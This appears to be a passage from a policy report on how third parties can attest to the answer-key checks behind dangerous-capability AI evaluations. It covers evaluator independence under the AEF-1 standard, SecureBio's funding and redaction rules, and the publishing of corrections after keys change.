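Some experts the Forum cites want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Wrong answer keys are another reason for openness, because they usually lower a model's score. A developer that uses a low score to argue that its model is safe should therefore have to show how well it checked the keys.

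### Asking a third party to vouch for the checks

STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive details if an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, has received them. The model report must confirm this and include a statement from the third party, known as an attestation. Reed and colleagues applied the same rule when they scored the three reports.

An attestation is only as good as the evidence behind it:

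| What the third party examined | What it can vouch for |
|---|---|
| A written summary from the owner | That the owner claims to have done the checks |
| The validators' dated answers and the adjudication records | That the checks took place and the published counts are right |
| A random sample of items, with their keys and records | That the owner settled the disputes in the sample sensibly |
| Blind answers to that sample from its own experts | Roughly how many keys are wrong |

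An attestation that reads "We reviewed the process and have no concerns" could describe any of these rows. A useful one would specify what the third party examined, who chose the sample, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion.

Checking the records takes little expertise. Suppose an owner says that two validators answered all 100 items blind, but 10 of the items had no blind answers. A third party that picked 10 records at random would have a 67% chance of finding at least one gap, and a 98% chance with 30 records. The records could use item numbers instead of the questions, so the third party wouldn't need to see anything hazardous. The third party has to choose the records itself, because an owner could pick 30 complete ones.

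Estimating the number of wrong keys is harder. If the third party's experts re-answered 30 of the 100 items and found three wrong keys, the whole test could have from 3 to about 24. A bigger sample would narrow the range but expose more items. It would also require more specialists, who are already scarce, and the owner may have used the best of them as validators.

### Is the third party independent?

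The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which released the standard in December 2025. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer must not control them through their organisation or finances. According to SecureBio's summary, AEF-1 also covers access to the model, control over the analysis, and the reporting of methods and results. These rules help readers judge the evaluator, but an independent evaluator can still use a test with incorrect answer keys.

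Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious loopholes. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or have an offer of one. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

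One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Readers could learn about the talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman links to as the source. The checklist question didn't cover this conflict, but the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts may have.

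Control by a competitor is another problem, because the standard's rule against control names only the developer whose system is being tested. According to Bak-Coleman, an evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

For hazardous biology, banning everyone with a recent tie to a developer could leave an owner with nobody qualified to check some items. It is more practical to have checkers disclose all ties to developers from the past four years, and to ban anyone who is negotiating a job with the developer.

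SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own rules for assessing models:

- **Funding:** It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for others. It discloses which applies and never accepts payment that depends on the result.
- **Redaction:** Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information. They can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also removes hazardous material, using BioTIER's set of requests that models should refuse or advice from outside experts. It tells readers if the redactions materially affect its conclusions.
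- **Errata:** It publishes corrections when it finds mistakes in its reports or changes its mind.

The redaction rule is especially useful because readers at least know whether the missing material matters. They have to rely on SecureBio's own statement about this, but a second organisation could confirm it.

The funding rule covers only payment for assessments, but SecureBio also licenses tests to several leading developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, calls for them to have no other significant commercial business with those companies. If SecureBio evaluators worked inside a company that licenses its tests, SecureBio would need to explain why the licence fees weren't significant.

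Developers usually choose their outside evaluators too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that companies select. It proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding. If that body also assigned the third party that vouches for a test's answer keys, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

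### Publishing corrections

Owners will keep finding wrong answer keys after they publish scores. Suppose an owner corrects six keys in a 100-item test on which a model scored 61%. The model's stored answers match five of the corrected keys and none of the old ones, so its score rises to 66%. If the safety threshold was 65%, the developer now has to reconsider a decision it made months ago.

SecureBio's rule on errata covers mistakes in its reports, but it doesn't mention re-scoring earlier models after an answer key changes. A test's owner could publish the number of corrected keys and every affected model's old and new scores without revealing any items. Epoch AI set a good precedent when it updated FrontierMath by publishing the number of corrections and re-scoring the models while keeping nearly all the problems private.
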